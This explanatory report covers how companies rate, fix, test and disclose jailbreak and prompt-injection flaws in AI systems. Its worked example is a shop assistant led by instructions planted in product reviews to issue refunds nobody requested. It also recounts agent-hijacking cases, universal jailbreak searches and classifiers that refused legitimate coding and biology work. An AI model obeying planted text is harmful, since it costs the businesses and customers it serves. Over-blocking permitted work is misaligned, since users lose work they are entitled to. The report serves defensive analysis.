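None of the three gives any weight to the unrequested refunds, the only part of the report that costs the retailer money. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues more broadly that a rating should reflect what the model can reach and do, because the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

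Software security has had this problem with CVSS, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a bug or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that includes such factors. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip the extra work of adding context to jailbreak scores, as they did with CVSS. It would prefer a standard developed through an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is building its own AI scoring system. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

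### Why developers' own ratings are disputed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to AI companies grading jailbreaks in their own models, often using unpublished criteria. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Standards also differ between companies, so one may treat a jailbreak as critical while another largely ignores it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He reports that even when FAR.AI finds the problems, companies dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to fix them.

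Researchers, too, have a reason to exaggerate severity if their payment depends on it. The developer also often has evidence that an outsider lacks, such as logs showing whether anyone has used the technique. These are reasons to let the developer submit evidence, but they don't require the developer to make the final decision.

Anthropic's draft partly addresses the objection, because the criteria are public and nobody can lower the result after scoring. But Anthropic still chooses the scores, and the most disputable one, capability gain, can end the process by itself. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a jailbroken model gives an attacker something new, as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5.

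Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft and want similar scales for other dangers. They also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leaders' approval to overrule the expert and would have to include each such case in published statistics. Appeals would require few resources because the expert would see only disputed cases. A company that overruled experts every month would have to explain why.

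### Rating the refund flaw and assigning the repair

The retailer can rate the refund flaw by estimating the damage. If a seller planted the instruction on a popular product's page and the assistant read it in 1,000 sessions a day, a 14% success rate would produce about 140 refunds a day, or $5,460 at $39 each. The retailer should treat the flaw as urgent even though it would get no points on any of the three scales.

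Severity depends on more than money. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some harms look minor for one person but serious across a population, so FLARE-AI collects separate ratings of individual and societal harm. For example, a customer might lose $39 because the assistant gave the wrong returns deadline. If it gives 2,000 customers the same wrong deadline, their total loss could be larger than the loss from a dramatic hack.

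Each repair then needs one named owner and a due date. An engineer on the payments team adds the missing consent check, and the person who manages the provider's contract sends the provider the test results for the model. If the retailer assigned the whole report to "the AI team", the payments code might go unfixed for weeks while everyone discussed the model.

The retailer is also rating the severity of a flaw in its own assistant, so it should tell the researcher the rating and the reasons for it, and let her appeal to someone outside the team that built the assistant.

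### Floods of weak reports

This process takes hours of skilled work per report, while AI tools can produce a convincing report in seconds. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of the surge in reports on HackerOne to February 2026. In the third quarter, the platform received 130% more reports than a year earlier. Public programmes had more trouble than private ones, and those covering open-source code had the most, partly because many people run similar AI tools on the same code and report the same bugs.

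In March, Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty programme, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). Many AI-generated reports had described bugs that didn't exist or hardly mattered. The new rule evidently wasn't enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026)), and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still accepts some reports through its cloud programme, and the change doesn't affect reports sent before October.

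Smaller projects have less capacity to handle a surge of reports. ITPro reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January after receiving a surge of AI-generated reports, including seven within 16 hours. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for bugs found in open-source software, has also paused new submissions, according to SecurityWeek.

AI also helps people find real bugs. Lee describes some AI-assisted reports as novel and well documented, and Google expected to pay more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). A ban on AI-assisted reports would therefore exclude valuable ones, and it would be nearly impossible to enforce.

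### What filters cost honest newcomers

Many programmes now filter reports by who sent them. Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its security team could handle. It began requiring a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. At first, newcomers could still send a limited number of reports, but since 19 February they haven't been able to submit through HackerOne at all, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They can still report a serious bug by contacting the project's security staff on Slack, but they have to be more persistent than someone with a record.

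HackerOne now requires an identity check before anyone can submit to a paid programme. Bugcrowd also limits its checks to paid programmes, leaving unpaid ones open so that newcomers can build a reputation. Newcomers who can't or won't show identity documents therefore have to work for free. Verified researchers may also have fewer opportunities. Bugcrowd says the flood of reports has made some organisations more wary of running bounties, and that some researchers are receiving fewer invitations.

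Other filters apply to the report itself. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells newcomers to include a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack succeeds. This is a fair request for most software bugs, but it can be unfair to someone reporting an intermittent AI flaw. The refund attack succeeds 14% of the time, so staff who ran it once would probably see it fail and might conclude that the researcher had made it up.

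HackerOne also uses AI agents to close spam, duplicates and other clear-cut reports. The agents handle nearly half of all reports, and Lee writes that they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. This is a good safeguard, though a first-time reporter may assume the decision is final. Lee doesn't say how often the agents wrongly close a valid report, or whether this happens more often to newcomers.

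Duplicate reports are harder to recognise for AI flaws, because two people can report the same weakness with different prompts. Researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that software should compare the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches. The retailer could group similar reports this way, but a person should check each group, because one report about planted reviews might involve refunds and another customers' addresses.

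The retailer can estimate whether a ban on newcomers would save money. Suppose it receives 100 reports a month, 60 of them from newcomers, and two of those 60 are valid. If each report takes half an hour to check at $40 an hour, checking the newcomers' reports costs $1,200, or $600 for each valid one. The refund flaw alone could cost nine times that in a day, so a ban would not be worth the savings.

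Software can also filter reports with less effort and without relying on the reporter's reputation. Each report should include a session ID, so the software can check whether that session exists and whether the assistant issued the refund described. An AI-written report of an imaginary refund would fail this check, but a first-time reporter's account of a real refund would pass as easily as an expert's. Some honest shoppers won't have the ID, so staff should search by account and time before closing a report without one.

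## Fixing a reported flaw and measuring what remains

The retailer has to fix the planted-review flaw, which caused unrequested refunds in 7 of 50 test sessions. The table groups possible fixes by what they change and gives a rough estimate of how long each takes.

| What changes | Remedy for the planted review | Speed | Side effects | Does it close the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Pay a refund only after the customer clicks to confirm it | Hours to days | One more click for every honest refund | Closes the route to unrequested refunds |
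| Tool permissions | Switch off the refund tool once the assistant has read a review | Hours to days | Some customers have to wait for a member of staff | Closes the same route in those sessions |
| Classifier | Screen reviews for hidden instructions | Days to weeks | Hides some harmless reviews | Narrows it |
| Model training | The provider trains the model to ignore instructions in reviews | Weeks to months | Can change unrelated behaviour | Narrows it for every application that uses the model |
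| Access | Let only verified buyers post reviews | Minutes to turn reviews off, weeks to add checks | Shuts out some honest reviewers | Narrows it, unless nobody can post |
| Monitoring only | Alert staff to refunds nobody requested | Hours | Takes reviewers' time | Leaves it open but limits the loss |

### Choosing what to change

The retailer should start by changing the code so that the refund function requires a click. A planted review then can't trigger a refund by itself, however cleverly it's worded. The retailer's code also has to write the text on the button, because if the model wrote it, a planted instruction could make the assistant label the refund button "See cleaning tips".

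The model still tends to follow planted instructions, though. The next planted review might make the assistant tell customers that a competitor's kettle is unsafe, which a refund check would not detect. The retailer should keep the case about the model open after the payments engineer closes the one about refunds.

Retraining the model targets the underlying behavior but rarely eliminates it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known prompt injections that arrive through search results and tool calls. GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, scored 0.91. Despite this large improvement, a shop still shouldn't let the model alone decide who gets a refund.

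Training can also improve one behaviour while making another worse. In OpenAI's biology tests, run without the models' classifiers, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1%. But the share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, an increase that a company measuring only refusals would have missed. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch those answers.

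Restricting access makes sense for abilities that some people need for legitimate work. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. It says it expects to keep the block until it can better limit such uses to people it knows to be legitimate. OpenAI already gives verified security workers more freedom through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Because someone could steal a verified account, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

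### Why some fixes take a day

In July 2025, a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

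SecurityWeek describes a similar case from 2026. The security company Zenity found a way to set up a hidden agent that took an attacker's orders by email and used services the victim had already connected. Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

These repairs were quick because each attack depended on ordinary software. An attack that needs several steps fails if any step fails, so a company can often stop it by correcting the code, even if the model can still be hijacked. If the corrected code requires the user's permission before acting, an attacker can't get around it by rewording the request.

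A jailbreak usually has no single place where a developer can fix it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a classifier always learns an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless requests. More examples improve the boundary, but some harmful requests will still be classified as harmless. A classifier trained on one reported wording may also catch similar wordings but miss a version that looks quite different.

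Some reported jailbreaks turn out to be software problems. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. A few concerned settings that let harmful content in or out without moderation. OpenAI could correct those settings directly, but for other reports it had to change how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers. Engineers should therefore check whether the attack reached a safeguard before they spend weeks retraining that safeguard.

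### Testing the repair

Suppose the provider gives the retailer a new version of the model, trained to resist planted instructions. An engineer runs the researcher's original attack in 300 new sessions, and the model never calls for a refund. By the rule of three, which the retailer also used to estimate missed abuse, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The exact bound, *p*, is the highest rate at which 300 independent failures in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time:

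*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. At that rate, 100 independent tries succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The next table gives the same calculation for other test sizes. The last column assumes that a planted review reaches 1,000 sessions a day and that nothing else stops the refunds.

| Tries, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate | Refunds per day at that rate |
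|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1 |

A clean result can also mean that the test broke. For example, the page may no longer load the review, so the model never sees the instruction. To check for this, the engineer should run the old version alongside the new one. If the attack still succeeds 14% of the time on the old version, a set of 50 tries would produce no refunds only about once in 2,000 sets, so getting no refunds from the old version would point to a fault in the test.

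She should also choose the number of tries in advance. If one of the 300 succeeds, the upper bound is about 1.6%, and she has to report that. If she instead kept restarting the test until 300 tries in a row failed, almost any fix would eventually look good.

### Testing other versions of the attack

The 1% bound applies only to the attacks the engineer tried. If she used one wording 300 times, she has learned very little about other wordings.

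Spreading the tries over more wordings helps. If she picks ten wordings at random from everything an attacker might write, tests each 30 times, and none works, up to 26% of possible wordings could still work, because she has sampled only ten. With 300 different wordings tried once each, the bound on the average success rate falls to 1%. But real attackers don't choose wordings at random, and they need only one that works, which they can keep using.

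Useful variants for the retailer would translate the instruction into another language, move it to a seller's product description or an answer to a customer's question, or ask for something other than a refund, such as a new delivery address. The engineer should then run a few hundred ordinary support requests, including legitimate ones for refunds, to see how many the repair blocks by mistake.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a safeguard's measured performance depends on the attacks used to test it. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged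 only 80.6% of a separate, deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity examples. Many of these were borderline cases, so the two results measure different things, but only the second gives much evidence about attacks the company hadn't just defended against.

### What monitoring adds to a partial fix

The 63% figure assumes that nobody interferes during the 100 tries. Suppose instead that each try has a 1% chance of success, and that after each failure there is a 20% chance that the company notices and bans the account. The chance that an account ever succeeds is

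0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker would need about 21 accounts, on average, for one success. A company should keep monitoring for an attack it has mostly blocked, because the failed tries are often easier to spot than the successful one.

The UK institute saw something like this in its 2025 work with OpenAI. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that testing could continue. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have gotten a real attacker's account banned.

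Bans matter even more when an attack has many steps. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the attacker's costs rise exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, but that depends on whether the attacker can retry after a failure. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of working, and the first failure ends it with a ban, only about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the attacker can retry each step, the whole attack takes only about 20 tries on average.

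### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's best public model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, while only a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

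Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this buffer the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to ensure that a minor jailbreak unblocks only these probably harmless requests.

Researchers at Amazon soon got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They decided to restrict access, and President Trump signed off soon after.

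On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it turned off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

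The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

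In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many tests the 99% is based on, how many extra false alarms there were, or whether the remaining failures are random or tied to certain requests. If 1% of tries get through at random, someone who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If certain requests always get through, repeating a blocked one won't help, but anyone who finds one that works can use it every time. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make either case less serious.

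### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its staff tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model they tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore placed the finding inside its safety margin, among tasks that are mostly routine defensive work.

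Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made the point about other models in its calls with the White House before the order, and that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes an official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

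In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that the company didn't take the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic disputes part of this account, saying that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy to carry out but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She also argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised a letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse the restrictions.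 He told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

The comparison with other models is the best public evidence about severity, and it favours Anthropic. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, came to a similar view. None of the officials quoted in these reports offers a competing test.

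The administration had more reason to worry on 12 June than is apparent in hindsight. Officials had to act before Anthropic and its partners had finished reviewing the evidence, which took another two weeks. They knew that somebody had bypassed the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking ability within days of its release, and they couldn't know what else the same approach might unlock. Their caution is supported by CNAS's report that the UK institute had developed its own jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Still, Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model.

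Even so, the order fit the problem poorly. A rule about nationality does not repair a classifier, and this one cut off everyone, including American defenders. CNAS lists milder responses, such as patching the jailbreak or limiting access to people with verified identities, and recommends that the government match its response to the assessed risk.

The new classifier's value is doubtful too. If Anthropic was right about the flaw's severity, it accepted more false alarms in ordinary programming to block something that many other models would do anyway. Fable 5's safeguards were already interfering with legitimate work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model before the suspension because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.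 Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a broad biology classifier, knowing that it would block many legitimate questions, and reworked those safeguards in August.

### Comparing safeguards across models

The major AI companies all use partial fixes, but some work far better than others. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

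| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Found | $58 for one that works in every area, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Probably more than $14,000 |

The two weakest models had hundreds of reliable jailbreaks between them, some using parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack, and that other companies already run defences against each type. The difference between models therefore comes largely from how much work each developer has done, and the fact that jailbreaks in general are inevitable doesn't explain why one costs only $58.

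The $14,000 figure is a lower bound from an unsuccessful search, and FAR.AI warns that it doesn't certify either model as secure. The headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, so a buyer can't use them to judge how much damage each model could do once jailbroken.

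By contrast, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol up to the July launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

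Both results can be right, because the testers had different advantages. The institute's staff could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers see none of this. FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques, and it may have tested the model after OpenAI's latest repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards look strong against people who reuse public jailbreaks but weak against experts who can see why each attempt failed. Most criminals are more like the people reusing jailbreaks, but a well-funded government could hire experts as skilled as the institute's staff.

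Safeguards can also be compared by how long experts take to break them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. He credited engineering effort, since more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the same rise, from minutes to several hours, in the institute's December 2025 report. Progress since then is less clear. In April 2026, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The institute had developed a stronger automated attack by then, so the similar time could mean that the defences had also improved.

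### Keeping a repair working

A repair can lose its value as models become more capable, even if the repair itself doesn't change. OpenAI's July system card reported that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets on its own. In December, the UK institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardened test network in every completed run, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the result, including the absence of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off, so the test shows the capabilities those safeguards now have to block. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time would be much more useful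 to an attacker on the newer models.

Updates can also bring back a flaw that engineers had fixed. Software teams guard against this with regression tests, which rerun the inputs that caused past failures after every change. The retailer can save the researcher's attack, the variants and the ordinary support requests, and rerun them all whenever the provider updates the model or somebody edits the system prompt. It should add new attacks as people discover them, or the tests will eventually measure only how well the assistant handles old ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more ambitious version for the company's web browser, in which an AI system trained by trial and error searches for new injections so that OpenAI can defend against them before criminals find them.

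The live assistant needs monitoring too, because its traffic will include attacks that nobody saved. After the repair, the alert for unrequested refunds should also count the model's attempts that the code blocks. If that number jumps from one a week to 30 in a day, someone has probably found a new wording for the attack, and the retailer can investigate before it loses money.

The person who found the flaw should also get a chance to test the repair, because they have already thought of one attack that the engineers missed. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, The Decoder reports. The retailer can avoid this by letting its researcher use the test page again before it closes her case.

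## Deciding when and how much to publish

The researcher who found the planted-review flaw wants to give a talk about it. The retailer's code now blocks any refund that the customer hasn't confirmed. But the provider's model still sometimes follows instructions hidden in reviews, and other shops use the same model. The researcher and the two companies have to agree on when she will give the talk and what her slides may show.

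### Why software has fixed embargoes

The fixed embargo gives the vendor a private period that ends on a known date. It is a compromise between two older positions, which Google (2010) set out. Supporters of "responsible disclosure" want the vendor to patch a bug before anyone else learns the details, so that users never face a publicly known bug without a patch. Supporters of "full disclosure" want to give everyone the details immediately. They argue that attackers may already be using the bug, and that publicity makes vendors fix it faster.

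Vendors seem to time their fixes to the disclosure deadline. Google Project Zero counted 1,927 bugs from February 2015, when it began allowing 14-day extensions, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238, or 13% of all fixes, during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It argues that this did little harm, because a typical report describes only one of several weaknesses that an attacker would have to combine. Anyone skilled enough to do that could probably find other bugs without the report.

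AI has weakened the case for a long embargo. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security analyst Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report that shoppers could check out of an online store without paying. He also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour.

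A simple model shows why this matters. If other people independently find a bug once every *T* days on average, the chance that it stays private for *d* days is

e^(−*d*/*T*)

If others rediscover a bug once a year on average, it has a 78% chance of staying private for 90 days. If they rediscover it once a month, that chance falls to 5%, and the chance of it staying private for even 30 days is only 37%. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a similar argument from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), that when one model finds a bug, another model is now more likely to find it too.

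### Testing the premises on an AI application

The case for an embargo depends on the assumptions that a fix exists, that users can install it, that the flaw belongs to one vendor, and that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Each assumption is less certain for the retailer's assistant than for a web browser.

A fix exists for the refund code but not for the model's tendency to follow planted text. The provider can make such attacks succeed less often, but a researcher who published after 90 days would still be describing an open flaw. Project Zero's reassurance about unfixed bugs doesn't apply well to jailbreaks either, because a working jailbreak is often the whole attack, and someone with no technical skill can paste it into a chat window.

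A provider that repairs a model it hosts can switch every user to the new version at once, so it has less need for the extra month that software companies used to get while patches spread. But the retailer's assistant may stay on an older snapshot of the model until an engineer changes the setting, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, can keep the vulnerable copy for good. Cattell and colleagues add that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the provider has repaired it. Outsiders then have trouble checking what a researcher publishes.

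The same flaw may also affect several companies' products. If one provider finishes its repair in two weeks and agrees to publication, the researcher's talk could expose customers of a competitor that doesn't know about the flaw. A shared embargo is hard to keep even for ordinary software. The Decoder describes a planned five-day embargo that security researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the makers of several versions of Linux. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of bug published it, before any version had a patch ready.

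Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. That makes sense when defenders can install a patch. But publishing the exact wording of a planted review would give shoppers nothing they could act on, and a thief could use it the same day. The general finding that hidden text in reviews can trigger refunds would be more useful to defenders, because other shops could stop their assistants from reading reviews or require a click before any refund.

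### Publishing part of the information

The last premise therefore holds for only some details, which is a reason to decide on each detail separately. Project Zero began doing something similar in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a bug, the team would publish the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but keep the technical details private.

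Project Zero doesn't think announcing a bug's existence helps attackers much, since all complex software has vulnerabilities. This argument is more convincing for Android than for a shop. If the retailer announced a serious unfixed flaw in an assistant whose main power is to issue refunds, thieves would have a good idea of where to look.

For an AI flaw, there are roughly five degrees of detail:

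- Existence: somebody has found a serious flaw.
- Affected products: the flaw is in the retailer's assistant, or in a named model.
- Class of weakness: the assistant follows instructions hidden in text it reads.
- Success rates: the attack worked in 7 of 50 sessions.
- Full prompts: the exact words that did it.

Success rates cut both ways. A company choosing a model needs them, but they also tell an attacker which model to try first.

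### Publishing on a fixed date

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains why Project Zero now publishes on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the bug. A bug's severity doesn't change the date, because it affects how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the bug. The team also finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

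The new rule also gives vendors more reason to patch early. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which it replaced, gave users 30 days to install a patch before details came out. A bug patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both now become public on day 90, so users get 43 days to install the early patch but only seven to install the late one.

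Bugs that attackers are already using are an exception and follow a separate Google policy. Project Zero may also publish early if the vendor asks or if the details are already public. On rare occasions it has allowed more time, and it published Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, after 216 days. Those flaws resemble a language model's weaknesses more than an ordinary bug does, because they lay in the design of products from several manufacturers.

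Vendors raised two objections while Project Zero was drafting the policy. They said they might fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more severe ones that had no deadline, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the period in stages. ITPro also quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects overloaded maintainers to "burn out and give up".

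A deadline for disclosing an AI flaw is useful when the developer could do more, and FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards suggests that some developers could. Setting a date to publish the flaw's existence and general type would put pressure on them. Publishing the prompt as well would greatly increase the risk while adding little pressure.

### Publishing only with the developer's consent

OpenAI and Anthropic take nearly the opposite approach in their programmes for biological jailbreaks, requiring participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this campaign into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but it still requires accepted applicants to sign an NDA.

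Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one. The test questions, classifier details and other participants' names are also confidential. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

Other programmes, including some of Anthropic's own, have looser terms.

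| Programme | What can become public | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological jailbreak programme | Nothing that the NDA covers | No date given |
| Anthropic's biological jailbreak programme | The programme's existence and the researcher's participation | At any time; jailbreaks only with consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | The researcher's findings | Once she and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
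| Anthropic's bounty for infrastructure and code | Vulnerabilities she found | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Google's main bounty programme | Reports that earned $10,000 or more, which Google publishes itself | At least 30 days after the fix |

Google's rule applies to reports submitted from 1 December 2026. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. The policy is generous, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks because the programme excludes them.

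The main reason for confidentiality is that a released jailbreak can do serious harm before the developer blocks it. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on a Friday evening and the developer blocks it on Monday, anyone who saved the answers over the weekend still has them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this risk is serious and that NDAs help with it.

Critics object to how much the nondisclosure agreements cover and how long they last. They argue that once a jailbreak no longer works, silence about it protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public. They also say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Policymakers can't see how often people break the safeguards or how quickly companies respond.

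Strict terms may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, and quote one potential applicant to OpenAI's programme who thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially if they may not get paid. These accounts don't show how many reports companies lose, but driving away a researcher who has a working jailbreak is risky.

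Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or after a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers about it.

This is a better rule than indefinite silence, though the developers have a stronger case for secrecy about resolved jailbreaks than Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge. Repeated testing of repaired safeguards shows that most fixes are partial, so somebody could adapt an old prompt until it works again. That is a good reason to keep the prompt secret for years, but it doesn't justify hiding that someone broke the safeguards in March and that the repair took three weeks.

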